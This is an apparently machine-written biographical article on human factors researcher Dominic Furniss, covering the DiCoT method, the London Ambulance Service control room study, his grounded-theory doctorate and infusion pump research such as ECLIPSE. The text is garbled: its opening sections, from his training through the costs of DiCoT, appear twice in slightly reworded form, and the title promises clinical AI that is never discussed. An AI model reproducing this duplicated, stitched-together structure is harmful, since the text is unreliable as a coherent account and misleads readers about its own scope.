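# Dominic Furniss: human factors research from infusion pumps to clinical AI

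## Training at UCL and the DiCoT method

Dominic Furniss is a British specialist in human factors (also called ergonomics), the study and design of work so that people, tools and organisations perform safely and well together. Most of his research is about medical devices and the hospital staff who use them. He and Ann Blandford, a researcher in human-computer interaction, devised Distributed Cognition for Teamwork (DiCoT), a method for describing how a team and its tools handle information.

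Furniss earned his MSc and PhD in human-computer interaction and human factors at University College London (UCL). The CSAuthors publication list *Dominic Furniss* dates his thesis to 2008 and his earliest papers to 2005. He then did research at the UCL Interaction Centre. *Dominic Furniss*, a profile on the site of Q, a British network for improving health care, mentions his work at the centre on ECLIPSE, a study of errors in intravenous infusion. He is now a senior consultant at Human Reliability Associates. Human Reliability's *Meet the team* credits him with three books and over 70 papers and lists DiCoT among the three creations he is most proud of. Most of this work is collaborative, and Blandford co-wrote much of it.

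### Some terms

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine into a patient at a set rate. A smart pump is an infusion pump with a drug library, which warns about or blocks doses outside set limits. An engineer can test either pump on a bench, but on a ward the pump is part of a larger system that includes nurses, prescriptions, hospital rules and the layout of the rooms. Researchers call this combination of people, technology, rules and surroundings a sociotechnical system.

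Work-as-imagined is work as rules describe it and designers suppose it happens, and work-as-done is work as people actually carry it out. Masci, Curzon and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using PVS to Support the Analysis of Distributed Cognition Systems* that written procedures cannot cover every situation, so the two can differ even when everyone is conscientious. Suppose a rule requires two nurses to check a dose and only one is free. She might wait, look for a colleague on the next ward, or check the dose twice herself. These everyday adjustments to conflicting demands and incomplete rules are called performance variability. They usually keep the work going, but occasionally one contributes to an accident. Safety-II, a term associated with the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, means studying how work usually goes right as well as how it fails. Q lists Safety-II among Furniss's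 particular interests.

### Distributed cognition

DiCoT rests on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking is spread across people, objects and their arrangement. Edwin Hutchins and his colleagues developed the theory in the early 1990s. Furniss, Garfield and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Cognition*, retell one of Hutchins's best-known cases, the airline cockpit. Safe landing speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew sets small markers called speed bugs on the speed dial. The pilot can then look at whether the needle is inside the marked range instead of recalling the figures and comparing them with a reading. Hutchins argued that the markers are more than a memory aid because they change the pilot's task.

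In the theory, cognition can be spread in three ways. Members of a group can share a cognitive process, a person can combine what is in his head with something outside it, and the product of earlier work can change the nature of later work, as the speed bugs do. This is useful for studying a workplace because an observer can watch a caller's words become an entry on a screen and then a card on somebody's desk, and from those visible changes infer a good deal about people's thinking, which she can't see directly.

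Distributed cognition lacked a procedure. Christine Halverson complained in 2002 that the theory did not name its constructs explicitly. *Learning Contextual Inquiry and Distributed Cognition* (Berndt, Furniss and Blandford, 2014) cites another reviewer who left it out of a survey of design techniques because no "real methods" had come of it. Researchers were told, in effect, to do ethnography. Several groups tried to provide a method, including Furniss and Blandford, who developed DiCoT.

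### How a DiCoT analysis works

Furniss and Blandford based DiCoT's structure on Contextual Design, an industrial method that Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt published in 1998. In its first stage, Contextual Inquiry, the analyst watches people in their workplace and questions them as they work, as an apprentice would question a master. The analyst then draws five diagrams of the work, called models. Furniss and Blandford kept the flow, physical and artefact models, and reinterpreted them in terms of information. They dropped the models of task sequence and workplace culture, and added social and evolutionary models.

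A typical analysis starts with information flow, which the analyst draws at three levels: first the system as a single box with its inputs and outputs; then the routine tasks and the communication between team members; then the events that break the routine. For the physical model, she draws the system's boundary around either a place, such as a desk or a room, or what a particular person can see, hear and reach. The artefact model covers only the tools that seem central to the work. Analysts treat the social and evolutionary models as optional, and Berndt and colleagues concede that both are less well developed.

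Each model comes with principles, 22 in all, which Furniss and Blandford extracted from the literature on distributed cognition. The analyst checks each diagram against them.

| Model | What the analyst records | Some of its principles |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How information moves between people and tools, and where it changes form | *Hub*: a point where channels meet and someone makes decisions. *Buffer*: a person or thing that holds information back until the recipient can deal with it. *Bandwidth*: face-to-face talk carries more than a telephone |
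| Physical layout | Where people and equipment are | *Horizon of observation*: what a person can see or hear from where she is |
| Artefacts | How the design of a tool helps or hinders thinking | *Representation-goal parity*: a display helps most when it shows how far the present state is from the desired one |
| Social | Roles, responsibilities and shared goals | *Overlap*: people who share responsibility can catch each other's errors |
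| Evolutionary | How the work came to have its present form | *Cultural heritage*: tools and habits carry the lessons of earlier workers |

At the end, the analyst has an account of how the system works and a list of places where information could get lost, arrive late or interrupt someone. She can also use the principles to think through a redesign before anyone carries it out.

### The ambulance control room

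Furniss and Blandford developed DiCoT in the control room of the London Ambulance Service. Blandford had already studied how the service's dispatchers make decisions, in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Emergency Ambulance Command and Control* (Wong and Blandford, 2001). Her 2006 case study with Furniss covers the whole room, and the two later returned to the same data with Masci and others.

The room has two areas. In one, call-takers answer emergency calls and pick out the important information. In the other, allocators decide which ambulance goes where. London is divided into seven sectors, each with its own desk, and the desks are arranged like the sectors on the map. When an incident falls near a boundary, or when a crew turns down a job and the allocator has to pass it to the next sector, she can speak directly to the allocator at the neighbouring desk. The desk for the fast response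 unit, which supports every sector in the most urgent cases, is in the middle of the room.

In DiCoT's terms, the floor plan helps staff coordinate. It puts the colleagues an allocator is most likely to need within her horizon of observation and lets her communicate with them by talking, the channel with the highest bandwidth.

Allocators also had a card for each incident and a tray with a slot for each ambulance. When a card was in a slot, anyone at the desk could see which ambulance was going to which incident. The empty slots showed how many ambulances were free, so nobody had to remember the state of the fleet. Two display boards similarly showed the whole room the number of calls waiting and the percentage answered within set times.

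A call-taker first confirms the caller's location and telephone number and asks where the incident is. As soon as she enters the location, the details appear at the right sector desk and keep updating as she types, so the allocator can start while the caller is still talking. The allocator checks whether the incident has already been reported, mentally picks an ambulance, and alerts the crew once the priority is known. This overlap must save time, but a description that followed only the official stages of a call could easily miss it.

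This kind of analysis helps a designer argue for or against a change. If a manager wanted to replace the cards with a list on each allocator's private screen, a designer using DiCoT would ask how the tray helped people work together, and whether a colleague could still see at a glance how many ambulances were free. The analysis can't determine whether the change would be worth making.

The later study by Masci and colleagues showed that DiCoT's prose descriptions can leave details vague. They translated the DiCoT models into the formal language of PVS, a program for checking proofs, with the original investigator taking part. Most of what they proved was simple, for example that desks within speaking distance do belong to adjacent sectors. But the translation also forced them to fill gaps in the prose. They had to give the display boards a maximum number of waiting calls, and then could not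 say what staff would do when that number was reached. They also formalised the manual for the call-takers' software and compared it with the observed practice, which directly tested work-as-imagined against work-as-done. One passage in the manual implied that a call-taker with several patients, and no age for them, might be unable to move on to the next question. These findings were leads for a further visit, not confirmed hazards, but they came from data that a competent analyst had already finished with. Masci and colleagues accept that, without formalisation, concepts in a DiCoT analysis can stay "hidden in the analyst's head".

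### The doctoral research

After helping to develop DiCoT, Furniss spent his doctorate studying why practitioners use the methods they do. His supervisors were Blandford and Paul Curzon, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London. In *A process and product*, a talk given in the year of the thesis, Furniss (2008) describes 22 semi-structured interviews, nine with usability practitioners who worked on websites and 13 with human factors practitioners in safety-critical industries. He chose the second group to challenge his conclusions from the first.

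He began with grounded theory, a qualitative research method that develops theory from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. The researcher labels interview passages with codes, compares them, and uses the emerging ideas to guide the next round of interviews. Furniss produced a network of 128 codes. To make sense of it, he used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps what a system does and how variation in one function affects others. Each function, such as writing a report or winning a client's trust, has six aspects (input, output, precondition, time, resources and control) that the analyst can use to link it to others.

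He concluded that practitioners choose methods that "positively resonate" with their context, to get the most out of limited resources. A method's value therefore depends not only on how well it finds problems but also on how well it suits the client, the team's skills and, in some industries, an auditor. Furniss, Curzon and Blandford later published a fuller model from the same interviews in *Exploring organisational competences in Human Factors and UX project work* (2017). The model has 29 functions in six areas: running the project, understanding the problem, relations with the client, staff development, the choice and evolution of methods, and documentation.

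Furniss sent a summary of the model to practitioners for comment. Ten of the 22 interviewees replied, as did eight people he had not interviewed, and they broadly agreed with it. Some said that auditing was not a significant part of their job, some found the model too complicated, and others wanted more detail. These replies are decent support for the model as a description of what practitioners recognise, but weaker evidence about what they do, since the study rests on interviews and people's accounts of their own work can be a kind of work-as-imagined too. A thesis by Rigotti at the University of Central Lancashire similarly found that user experience practitioners selected methods to suit the context and tailored them.

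In 2011 Furniss, Blandford and Curzon published "Confessions from a grounded theory PhD", an account of experiences and lessons from the doctorate, at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Furniss had already described what went wrong in the analysis in a 2008 talk. Pen-and-paper diagrams were too hard to change. The FRAM software made links easy to add, but he added so many that he could no longer read the diagram, and he noticed that he was "managing representation not analysis". He finally cut sticky notes into hexagons and arranged the entire network beside his desk before drawing it on a computer. He concluded that the form of a display affects what an analyst can think, which applies the idea of distributed cognition to his own work.

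He also shortened the analysis deliberately. The version of FRAM he used had 11 performance conditions to consider for each function, so 29 functions would have required 319 gradings. He recorded only the key conditions and graded none systematically, because he expected the results not to justify the effort.

In *More than a bit of coding*, Cole and Gillies (2022) argue that researchers in human-computer interaction often misunderstand grounded theory, and that much work described as grounded theory is not. Furniss did analyse his interviews while he was still conducting them, as the method requires. But he brought FRAM's six aspects to the data as categories, so the final model is better described as a hybrid.

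### What DiCoT costs and what it leaves out

If practitioners choose methods that fit their constraints, it matters how hard DiCoT is to learn. Berndt and colleagues tested this on a single novice, Erik Berndt, an intern with a background in psychology. He spent five weeks learning and applying Contextual Inquiry and another five on DiCoT, and kept a diary throughout. Furniss mentored him and Blandford oversaw the project. Berndt observed 11 operations over 40 hours in the operating theatres of a London hospital.

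He found DiCoT the harder of the two. It had no single guide, only scattered papers whose authors "interpret the models in very different ways". Well into the second half he was still writing, "What is an information transformation, who is a buffer?" Furniss and Blandford had assumed that the links between models and principles were obvious and the differences between published studies trivial. They reported that neither was true for a newcomer.

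The extra effort uncovered more problems. After the first five weeks, the team believed that work in the theatre was highly optimised. Berndt had marked two problems on his flow model from Contextual Inquiry, but he marked eleven on his DiCoT flow models. For instance, syringe pumps shared one stand, so a higher pump could block the view of a lower one. When one anaesthetist left the room, the other no longer had a second anaesthetist watching and had to rely on the telephone. The evolutionary model also helped the researchers correct a mistake. They had meant to recommend better instructions for a pump mode that anaesthetists rarely used, but through the model they noticed that the mode needed monitoring equipment the hospital had not installed.

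I would not use the counts of eleven and two to rank the methods, because the same person did both analyses in the same theatres and had five weeks' more experience when starting the DiCoT analysis.

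## Training at UCL and the DiCoT method

Dominic Furniss is a British specialist in human factors (also called ergonomics), the study and design of work so that people, tools and organisations perform safely and well together. Most of his research is about medical devices and the hospital staff who use them. With Ann Blandford, a researcher in human-computer interaction, he devised Distributed Cognition for Teamwork (DiCoT), a method for describing how a team and its tools handle information.

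Furniss took his MSc and PhD in human-computer interaction and human factors at University College London (UCL). The CSAuthors publication list *Dominic Furniss* dates his thesis to 2008 and his earliest papers to 2005. He then did research at the UCL Interaction Centre. *Dominic Furniss*, a profile on the site of Q, a British network for improving health care, mentions his work at UCL on ECLIPSE, a study of errors in intravenous infusion. He is now a senior consultant at Human Reliability Associates. Human Reliability's *Meet the team* credits him with three books and over 70 papers, and lists DiCoT as one of the three creations he is most proud of. He did most of this work with others, and Blandford co-wrote much of it.

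### Some terms

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine into a patient at a set rate. A smart pump also has a drug library, which warns about or blocks doses outside set limits. An engineer can test either pump on a bench, but on a ward it is part of a larger system that includes nurses, prescriptions, hospital rules and the layout of the rooms. Researchers call this combination of people, technology, rules and surroundings a sociotechnical system.

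Work-as-imagined is work as rules describe it and designers expect it to happen, and work-as-done is work as people actually carry it out. Masci, Curzon and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using PVS to Support the Analysis of Distributed Cognition Systems* that written procedures cannot cover every situation, so the two can differ even when everyone is conscientious. Suppose a rule requires two nurses to check a dose and only one is free. She might wait, look for a colleague on the next ward, or check the dose twice herself. These everyday adjustments to conflicting demands and incomplete rules are called performance variability. They mostly keep the work going, but occasionally one contributes to an accident. Safety-II, associated with the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is an approach to studying how work usually goes right as well as how it fails. Q lists Safety-II among Furniss's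 particular interests.

### Distributed cognition

DiCoT is based on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking is spread across people, objects and their arrangement. Edwin Hutchins and his colleagues developed the theory in the early 1990s. Furniss, Garfield and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Cognition*, retell one of Hutchins's best-known cases, the airline cockpit. Safe landing speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew sets small markers called speed bugs on the speed dial. A pilot can then check whether the needle is inside the marked range instead of recalling the figures and comparing them with a reading. Hutchins argued that the markers do more than aid memory, because they change the pilot's task.

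Under the theory, cognition can be spread in three ways. Members of a group can share a cognitive process, a person can combine what is in their head with something outside it, and the product of earlier work can change the nature of later work, as the speed bugs do. This is useful for studying a workplace, because an observer can watch a caller's words become an entry on a screen and then a card on somebody's desk, and can infer from those changes a good deal about the thinking she cannot see.

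Distributed cognition theory lacked a procedure. Christine Halverson complained in 2002 that it did not name its constructs explicitly, and *Learning Contextual Inquiry and Distributed Cognition* (Berndt, Furniss and Blandford, 2014) cites another reviewer who left it out of a survey of design techniques because no "real methods" had come of it. Researchers were, in effect, advised to do ethnography. Several groups tried to develop a procedure, and Furniss and Blandford's attempt was DiCoT.

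### How a DiCoT analysis works

Furniss and Blandford took DiCoT's basic structure from Contextual Design, an industrial method that Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt published in 1998. In its first stage, Contextual Inquiry, the analyst watches people in their workplace and questions them as they work, as an apprentice would question a master. The analyst then draws five diagrams of the work, called models. Furniss and Blandford kept the flow, physical and artefact models, and reinterpreted them in terms of information. They dropped the models of task sequence and workplace culture, and added social and evolutionary models.

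The analyst typically starts by drawing the information flow at three levels: first the system as a single box with its inputs and outputs, then the routine tasks and the communication between team members, and then the events that break the routine. For the physical model, she sets the system's boundary around either a place, such as a desk or a room, or what a particular person can see, hear and reach. The artefact model covers only tools that seem central to the work. The social and evolutionary models are optional, and Berndt and colleagues concede that these two are less well developed.

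Each model has a set of principles, 22 in all, which Furniss and Blandford drew from the literature on distributed cognition. The analyst checks each diagram against them.

| Model | What the analyst records | Some of its principles |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How information moves between people and tools, and where it changes form | *Hub*: a point where channels meet and someone makes decisions. *Buffer*: a person or thing that holds information back until the recipient can deal with it. *Bandwidth*: face-to-face talk carries more than a telephone |
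| Physical layout | Where people and equipment are | *Horizon of observation*: what a person can see or hear from where she is |
| Artefacts | How the design of a tool helps or hinders thinking | *Representation-goal parity*: a display helps most when it shows how the present state relates to the desired one |
| Social | Roles, responsibilities and shared goals | *Socially distributed cognition*: people with overlapping responsibilities can catch each other's errors |
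| Evolutionary | How the work came to have its present form | *Cultural heritage*: tools and habits carry the lessons of earlier workers |

At the end she has an account of how the system works and a list of places where information could get lost, arrive late or interrupt someone. She can also use the principles to think through a redesign before anyone carries it out.

### The ambulance control room

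Furniss and Blandford developed DiCoT in the control room of the London Ambulance Service. Blandford had already studied decision making at the service with Wong, in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Emergency Ambulance Command and Control* (2001). Furniss and Blandford's 2006 case study covers the whole room, and Masci and colleagues, including both of them, later reused its data.

In one area of the room, call-takers answer emergency calls and pick out the important details. In the other, allocators decide which ambulance goes where. London is divided into seven sectors, each with its own desk, and the desks are arranged like the sectors on the map, so neighbouring sectors have neighbouring desks. When an incident falls near a boundary, or a crew turns down a job and the allocator has to pass it to the next sector, she can speak to the neighbouring desk from her own. The desk for the fast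 response unit, which supports every sector in the most urgent cases, is in the middle of the room.

In DiCoT's terms, the floor plan helps staff coordinate. It puts the colleagues an allocator is most likely to need within her horizon of observation and lets her talk to them, which is the channel with the highest bandwidth.

Allocators also had a tray with a slot for each ambulance. They put the card for an incident in the slot of the ambulance going to it, so anyone at the desk could see where ambulances were being sent and how many were free without having to remember. Two display boards showed the whole room the number of calls waiting and the percentage answered within set times.

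A call-taker first confirms the caller's location and telephone number and asks where the incident is. As soon as she enters the location, the details appear at the right sector desk and keep updating as she types, so the allocator can start while the caller is still talking. The allocator checks whether the incident is new or already reported, mentally picks an ambulance, and alerts the crew once she knows the priority. This overlap between the two jobs must save time, but a description that followed only the official stages of a call could easily miss it.

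Designers can use this kind of analysis to argue for or against a change. If a manager wanted to replace the cards with a list on each allocator's private screen, a designer using DiCoT would ask whether colleagues could still see at a glance how many ambulances were free, as they could with the tray. The analysis can't determine whether the change would be worth making.

In the later study, Masci and colleagues translated the DiCoT models into the formal language of PVS, a program for checking proofs, with the original investigator taking part. Some of what they proved was simple, such as that desks within speaking distance belong to adjacent sectors. But the translation also exposed a weakness, because it forced them to specify things that the prose had left vague. They had to set a maximum number of waiting calls for the display boards, which raised the question of what happens when that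 limit is reached. They also formalised the manual for the call-takers' software and compared it with observed practice, a direct test of work-as-imagined against work-as-done. One passage in the manual implied that a call-taker who had several patients, and no ages for them, might be unable to move on to the next question. These were leads for a further visit, not confirmed hazards. Still, they came from data that a competent analyst had already finished with, and Masci and colleagues accept that concepts in such an analysis can otherwise lie "hidden in the analyst's head".

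### The doctoral research

After helping to develop DiCoT, Furniss spent his doctorate studying why practitioners use the methods they do. His supervisors were Blandford and Paul Curzon, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London. *A process and product* (Furniss, 2008), a talk from the year of the thesis, describes 22 semi-structured interviews, nine with usability practitioners who worked on websites and 13 with human factors practitioners in safety-critical industries. He included the second group to challenge his conclusions from the first.

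Furniss began with grounded theory, a qualitative research method that builds theory from the data. Instead of starting with a hypothesis, the researcher labels passages of the interviews with codes, compares them, and uses the emerging ideas to plan the next round of interviews. This produced a network of 128 codes. To make sense of it, he turned to the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps what a system does and how variation in one function affects others. A function might be writing a report or winning a client's trust. The analyst can link each function to others through six aspects: input, output, precondition, time, resources and control.

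He concluded that practitioners choose methods that "positively resonate" with their context, to get the most out of limited resources. A method's value therefore depends on how well it suits the client, the team's skills and, in some industries, an auditor, as well as on how well it finds problems. In a later paper, *Exploring organisational competences in Human Factors and UX project work* (2017), Furniss, Curzon and Blandford analysed the same interviews and described 29 functions in six areas: running the project, understanding the problem, client relations, staff development, the choice and evolution of methods, and documentation.

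Furniss sent a summary of the model to practitioners for comment. Ten of the 22 interviewees replied, as did eight people he had not interviewed, and they broadly agreed with it. Some said that auditing was not a significant part of their job, some found the model too complicated, and others wanted more detail. The replies are decent evidence that practitioners recognise the model's description, but weaker evidence about what they do, because the study rests on interviews and people's accounts of their own work can also be a kind of work-as-imagined. A thesis by Rigotti at the University of Central Lancashire had similar findings, though, as the user experience practitioners in it also selected methods to suit the context and tailored them.

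In 2011 Furniss, Blandford and Curzon published "Confessions from a grounded theory PhD", an account of experiences and lessons from the doctorate, at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Furniss had already spoken openly about his trouble with the analysis in a 2008 talk. Pen-and-paper diagrams were too hard to change. The FRAM software made links easy to add, but he added so many that he could no longer read the diagram, and he noticed that he was "managing representation not analysis". He eventually cut sticky notes into hexagons, arranged the entire network beside his desk, and only then drew it on a computer. He concluded that the form of a display affects what an analyst is able to think, which applies the idea of distributed cognition to his own work.

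He also deliberately simplified FRAM. The version he used had 11 performance conditions to consider for each function, or 319 gradings for 29 functions. He recorded only the key conditions because he expected grading them all to add little for the effort.

Cole and Gillies (2022) argue in *More than a bit of coding* that researchers in human-computer interaction tend to misunderstand grounded theory, and that research claiming to use it often does not. Furniss analysed his data while he was still interviewing, as grounded theory requires, but FRAM's six aspects were categories he brought to the data, so the final model is a hybrid.

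### What DiCoT costs and what it leaves out

If practitioners choose methods that fit their constraints, it matters how hard DiCoT is to learn. Erik Berndt and colleagues studied this with a single novice, Berndt himself, who was an intern with a background in psychology. He spent five weeks learning and applying Contextual Inquiry and another five on DiCoT, and kept a diary throughout. Furniss mentored him and Blandford oversaw the project. Berndt observed 11 operations over 40 hours in the operating theatres of a London hospital.

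He found DiCoT the harder of the two. It had no single guide, only scattered papers whose authors "interpret the models in very different ways". Well into the second half, he was still writing, "What is an information transformation, who is a buffer?" Furniss and Blandford had assumed that the links between models and principles were obvious and that the differences between published studies were trivial, but they reported that neither was true for a newcomer.

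After the first five weeks, the team believed that work in the theatre was highly optimised, but the extra effort revealed more problems. Berndt marked two in his flow model from Contextual Inquiry and eleven in his DiCoT flow models. For instance, syringe pumps shared one stand, so a higher pump could block the view of a lower one. When one anaesthetist left the room, the other lost a second observer and had to rely on the telephone. The researchers had also thought that a rarely used pump mode needed better instructions, until the evolutionary model led them to notice that it needed monitoring equipment the hospital had not installed.

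Eleven against two is not a fair comparison, though, because the same person did both analyses and had five more weeks' experience of the theatres when starting the DiCoT one. The authors suspect that some of the later problems emerged for that reason. In 2014, Sellberg and Lindblom independently compared Contextual Inquiry with two methods based on distributed cognition, but did not include DiCoT. Their literature review favoured the distributed cognition methods for describing work and Contextual Inquiry for informing design. When they applied all three to 30 hours of observation in dental clinics, they found even Contextual Inquiry much harder to learn than its literature suggested.

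DiCoT is also best suited to a small team in one place with a shared goal. Berndt learned from the cultural model, one of the two that Furniss and Blandford had dropped, that hospital-wide purchasing had left the department with devices with inconsistent interfaces. His DiCoT analysis did not address this. In a later study of a blood glucose meter, Furniss and others extended the method with three layers that run from the bedside through the ward to the hospital and beyond. In their 2019 chapter, Furniss and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may also neglect individuals and emotions. They advise analysts to use the principles as prompts, not as a checklist. That is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement.

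Halverson had raised a deeper doubt about whether the successes of distributed cognition come from the theory or simply from spending a long time watching people work. The 2019 chapter responds with a project on the medication lists that patients carry, in which the team went through the DiCoT principles before any fieldwork. The idea of an information hub led them to conjecture that patients who regard their general practitioner as the hub may see no need for a list, while those whose care is fragmented become the hub themselves and carry one. The example shows that the theory can produce questions without ethnography, but not whether they are better than the questions an experienced pharmacist would have come up with.

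A DiCoT analysis does not produce error rates. Berndt could report that one pump might hide another, but not how often anyone misread a pump because of it. A client who has to quantify a risk would need a different method.

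## Studies of infusion pumps and other devices in hospitals

Furniss continued to use DiCoT on hospital wards. To find out how often things went wrong, he and his colleagues ran a much larger study in 2015 and 2016, in which hospital staff across England checked more than 2,000 infusions.

### CHI+MED and "unremarkable errors"

Most of the ward research belonged to CHI+MED (Computer-Human Interaction for Medical Devices), a project on the safety of programmable devices such as infusion pumps. It ran for six years from late 2009, with £5.7 million in initial funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. According to CHI+MED's *About*, the project aimed to transform how people design, buy and use these devices, so that errors become rarer and do less damage. Blandford led the project, as Occupational Health & Safety's *$9.7 Million Grant Funds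 Interactive Medical Devices Research* (2009) reported. Her partners were at Queen Mary, City and Swansea universities and at two hospitals. Furniss, one of the UCL researchers, studied devices in use on wards, while others on the project ran laboratory experiments or built mathematical models.

Furniss, Blandford and Astrid Mayer, of the oncology department at the Royal Free hospital in London, started from ordinary work rather than working backwards from harm, as accident investigators do. Their 2011 paper "Unremarkable errors" is about small disturbances in the use of infusion pumps, such as when a nurse enters the wrong number and then corrects it, or forgets to tell a patient how long the treatment will last. Nobody is likely to file an incident report about either, so a hospital that relies on reports will not learn that a keypad makes mistyping likely. According to CHI+MED's *Normal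 use*, people may not remark on an error because they do not notice it, find it uninteresting or normal, or do not want to draw attention to it.

These small errors give designers far more to learn from than accidents do. But a mistyped number that the nurse corrects has harmed nobody, so designers need other evidence to tell which slips would be harmful if she missed them.

Errordiary, a public online collection of everyday errors, started in 2009. Anyone could post a short entry through Twitter or the project's website. One contributor had mixed up the knobs for the strength and the amount of coffee and got an overflowing mug of weak coffee. Gould, Furniss and colleagues (2014), in *MOODs*, write that the collection was meant to be useful for research, teaching and the contributors themselves. By then it had over 2,000 entries from more than 130 people. The team had hoped to involve medical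 staff, but they were reluctant because they feared disciplinary action and did not want to give a bad impression of their services. Errordiary is therefore a good source of examples of everyday errors and the tricks people use to avoid them, but it provides little evidence about error in hospitals.

### The blood glucose meter

*Exploring medical device design and use through layers of Distributed Cognition* (Furniss, Masci and colleagues, 2015) examines a blood glucose meter that a London teaching hospital had just introduced on a 24-bed oncology ward. Furniss did about 150 hours of fieldwork over 11 days and four nights, and accompanied staff for 26 episodes of glucose monitoring. He also interviewed a diabetes specialist nurse and a biochemist, and Paolo Masci compared the manual with what Furniss had seen.

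Unlike the old meter, the new one scanned barcodes to identify the patient and the member of staff, and it uploaded each reading to a central database. This let specialists elsewhere in the hospital monitor readings from the ward. The researchers included these specialists by putting the person using the device at the centre of the analysis and applying DiCoT's five models at each layer, from the bedside out to the hospital.

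A healthcare assistant used three test strips for one reading because he applied the blood before the meter was ready. The only signal that it was ready was a small icon of a drop, which he missed while preparing the meter outside a side room instead of at the bedside as usual. The researchers suggested a large countdown on the screen.

Some other problems that looked like device faults came from decisions made elsewhere. The meter locked users out if nobody had done a quality control check in the past 24 hours, and staff blamed the design. The manufacturer had provided an emergency override, but the specialists who configured the meter had chosen not to enable it. Staff also worried that they could not test a visitor who collapsed, because visitors have no patient number. The specialists thought the nurses should know that they could enter 2222 or 9999 instead. Emergency department staff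 often used these codes, but many staff on the oncology ward, who rarely needed them, had never heard of them.

In 2014, Furniss, Blandford and Mayer reported a case in which ward staff thought the manufacturer was responsible for frequent alarms, but hospital management had chosen the alarm setting. Staff who wanted it changed needed to ask management, because a complaint to the manufacturer would have achieved nothing.

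The case for the layers as a method is weaker. The researchers arrived at them during the analysis, after Blandford pointed out that her colleagues kept moving between levels, and then filled in the missing parts. They credit the framework with ideas such as designing the meter to support a whole round of patients instead of one reading at a time. They accept that they might have thought of this anyway, and call for studies that use the framework from the start. The framework also suits a device that stays on one ward better than one that travels, such as a community nurse's infusion pump.

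Research papers seldom explain how to do this kind of fieldwork, so Furniss, Blandford and four others edited two volumes titled *Fieldwork for Healthcare*. In the first, Furniss, O'Kane and colleagues collected researchers' personal accounts of gaining access, gathering data and coping with emotions, in places from operating theatres to patients' homes. In the second, Furniss, Randell and colleagues (2014) drew the lessons together as guidance.

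### How ECLIPSE worked

The emergency department and the oncology ward of one hospital differed over a four-digit code, so a study of one ward was a poor guide to practice across the country. ECLIPSE (Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors), which the National Institute for Health Research funded, followed CHI+MED and covered 16 English NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The team chose trusts that differed in size, location, safety record and use of smart pumps.

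Each trust supplied a pair of observers from its own staff, usually a nurse and a pharmacist. The researchers trained them and asked them to read the trust's policies. The pair then spent about a day in each clinical area. Most trusts included general medicine, general surgery and critical care, and some included children's wards and cancer day units. The observers compared every running infusion with the prescription and local policy. If something differed, they could ask staff why, and they raised any suspected error so that staff could correct it.

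The research team then drafted a report for each trust and reviewed it with the observers, who sometimes corrected the data. At one site they realised only then that critical care labels lacked a date the policy required. Finally, focus groups of local staff discussed the policies and why people departed from them. Altogether the observers collected data on 2,008 infusions and 1,326 patients.

Local observers knew whom to ask, and nurses were less likely to change their behaviour for them than for a stranger. But they could overlook bad habits they shared, and the team could not measure whether different pairs would have judged the same infusion alike. The observers did not watch anyone prepare or set up an infusion, so they missed errors that staff had already corrected.

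### Departures from procedure

*Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Lyons and colleagues, 2018) reports how often staff departed from local rules on labels, records and patient identification. Staff deviated at least once in 961 of the 2,008 infusions (47.9%). Rates at individual trusts ranged from 9.9% to 100%.

The differences between trusts don't necessarily show which were more careful, because the trusts had different rules. The most common deviation, in 26.8% of infusions, concerned labels on the giving set, the tubing that carries the fluid to the patient. Eight of the 16 trusts had no general rule about labelling it, so nurses there had no such rule to break. The figures for four trusts, which the study identifies by letter, show the effect.

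| Trust | Local rule on labelling tubing | Infusions with a tubing label deviation | Infusions with any procedural or documentation deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Label every line with the date and time of connection | 100% | 100% |
| K | Label every line with details of the medicine, the patient, the expiry time and whoever prepared it | 83.5% | 93.2% |
| A | Label only to tell several lines apart or to show when to change one | 7.8% | 36.7% |
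| M | No trust-wide rule | None recorded | 9.9% |

Trusts M and P could classify the same nursing work differently, one as compliant and the other as deviant. At Trust P, staff labelled tubing only in critical care, when they needed to tell drugs apart, and never with the date and time. Work-as-imagined clearly differed from work-as-done at Trust D, where even the observers did not discover until late in the study that their trust required labels on all tubing, because the rule was in a policy on cannulas.

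Policy does not fully explain the differences between trusts. Trust N had no general rule on tubing either, yet 62.1% of its infusions had a deviation. Many of these deviations were gaps in administration records or on the labels for added medicines. Trust F had no problems with identity wristbands, possibly because it had already been auditing them. The researchers did not collect data on staffing or workload. Each trust's rate is based on 73 to 282 infusions, from about one day per clinical area, and might have been higher or lower in another week.

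The focus groups explained some of the deviations. Nurses at Trust B saw little point in writing a batch number on a bag they would throw away after 20 minutes. At Trust P, the second signature was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses in the group thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. This misunderstanding worries me more than the missing batch numbers, because the record could be complete, with both signatures, even if nobody had checked the pump.

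### The paracetamol bottle

One case shows why observers had to ask questions before they classified anything. They found a 1,000 mg bottle of paracetamol running into a patient whose prescription was for 675 mg. The whole bottle would have given the patient nearly 50% more than prescribed.

The nurse explained that she or a colleague had taken out 325 mg before starting the infusion, which left 675 mg, so the dose was correct. But nobody had written the change on the bottle, and nurses said this was normal on the ward. The case was recorded as a documentation problem, not a medication error.

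As far as anyone could tell, this was safe for the patient, but a colleague who took over would have had to know the ward's custom. Furniss and colleagues imagine a nurse elsewhere who hangs a full 1,000 mg bottle and plans to stop it early. An agency nurse then takes over and lets it finish, as she would at her usual hospital. Either habit can work among people who share it, but a label would help someone who doesn't, so the rule seems worth keeping in this case.

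### Medication errors and harm

The second main paper, *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018), analyses the same infusions with a different measure. The measure covers procedural lapses as well as wrong rates, doses and drugs, and sorts them all by potential harm. The observers rated each deviation on a severity scale, and clinicians in the research team reviewed the doubtful and more serious cases. Minor or harmless deviations counted as discrepancies, and the rest as errors.

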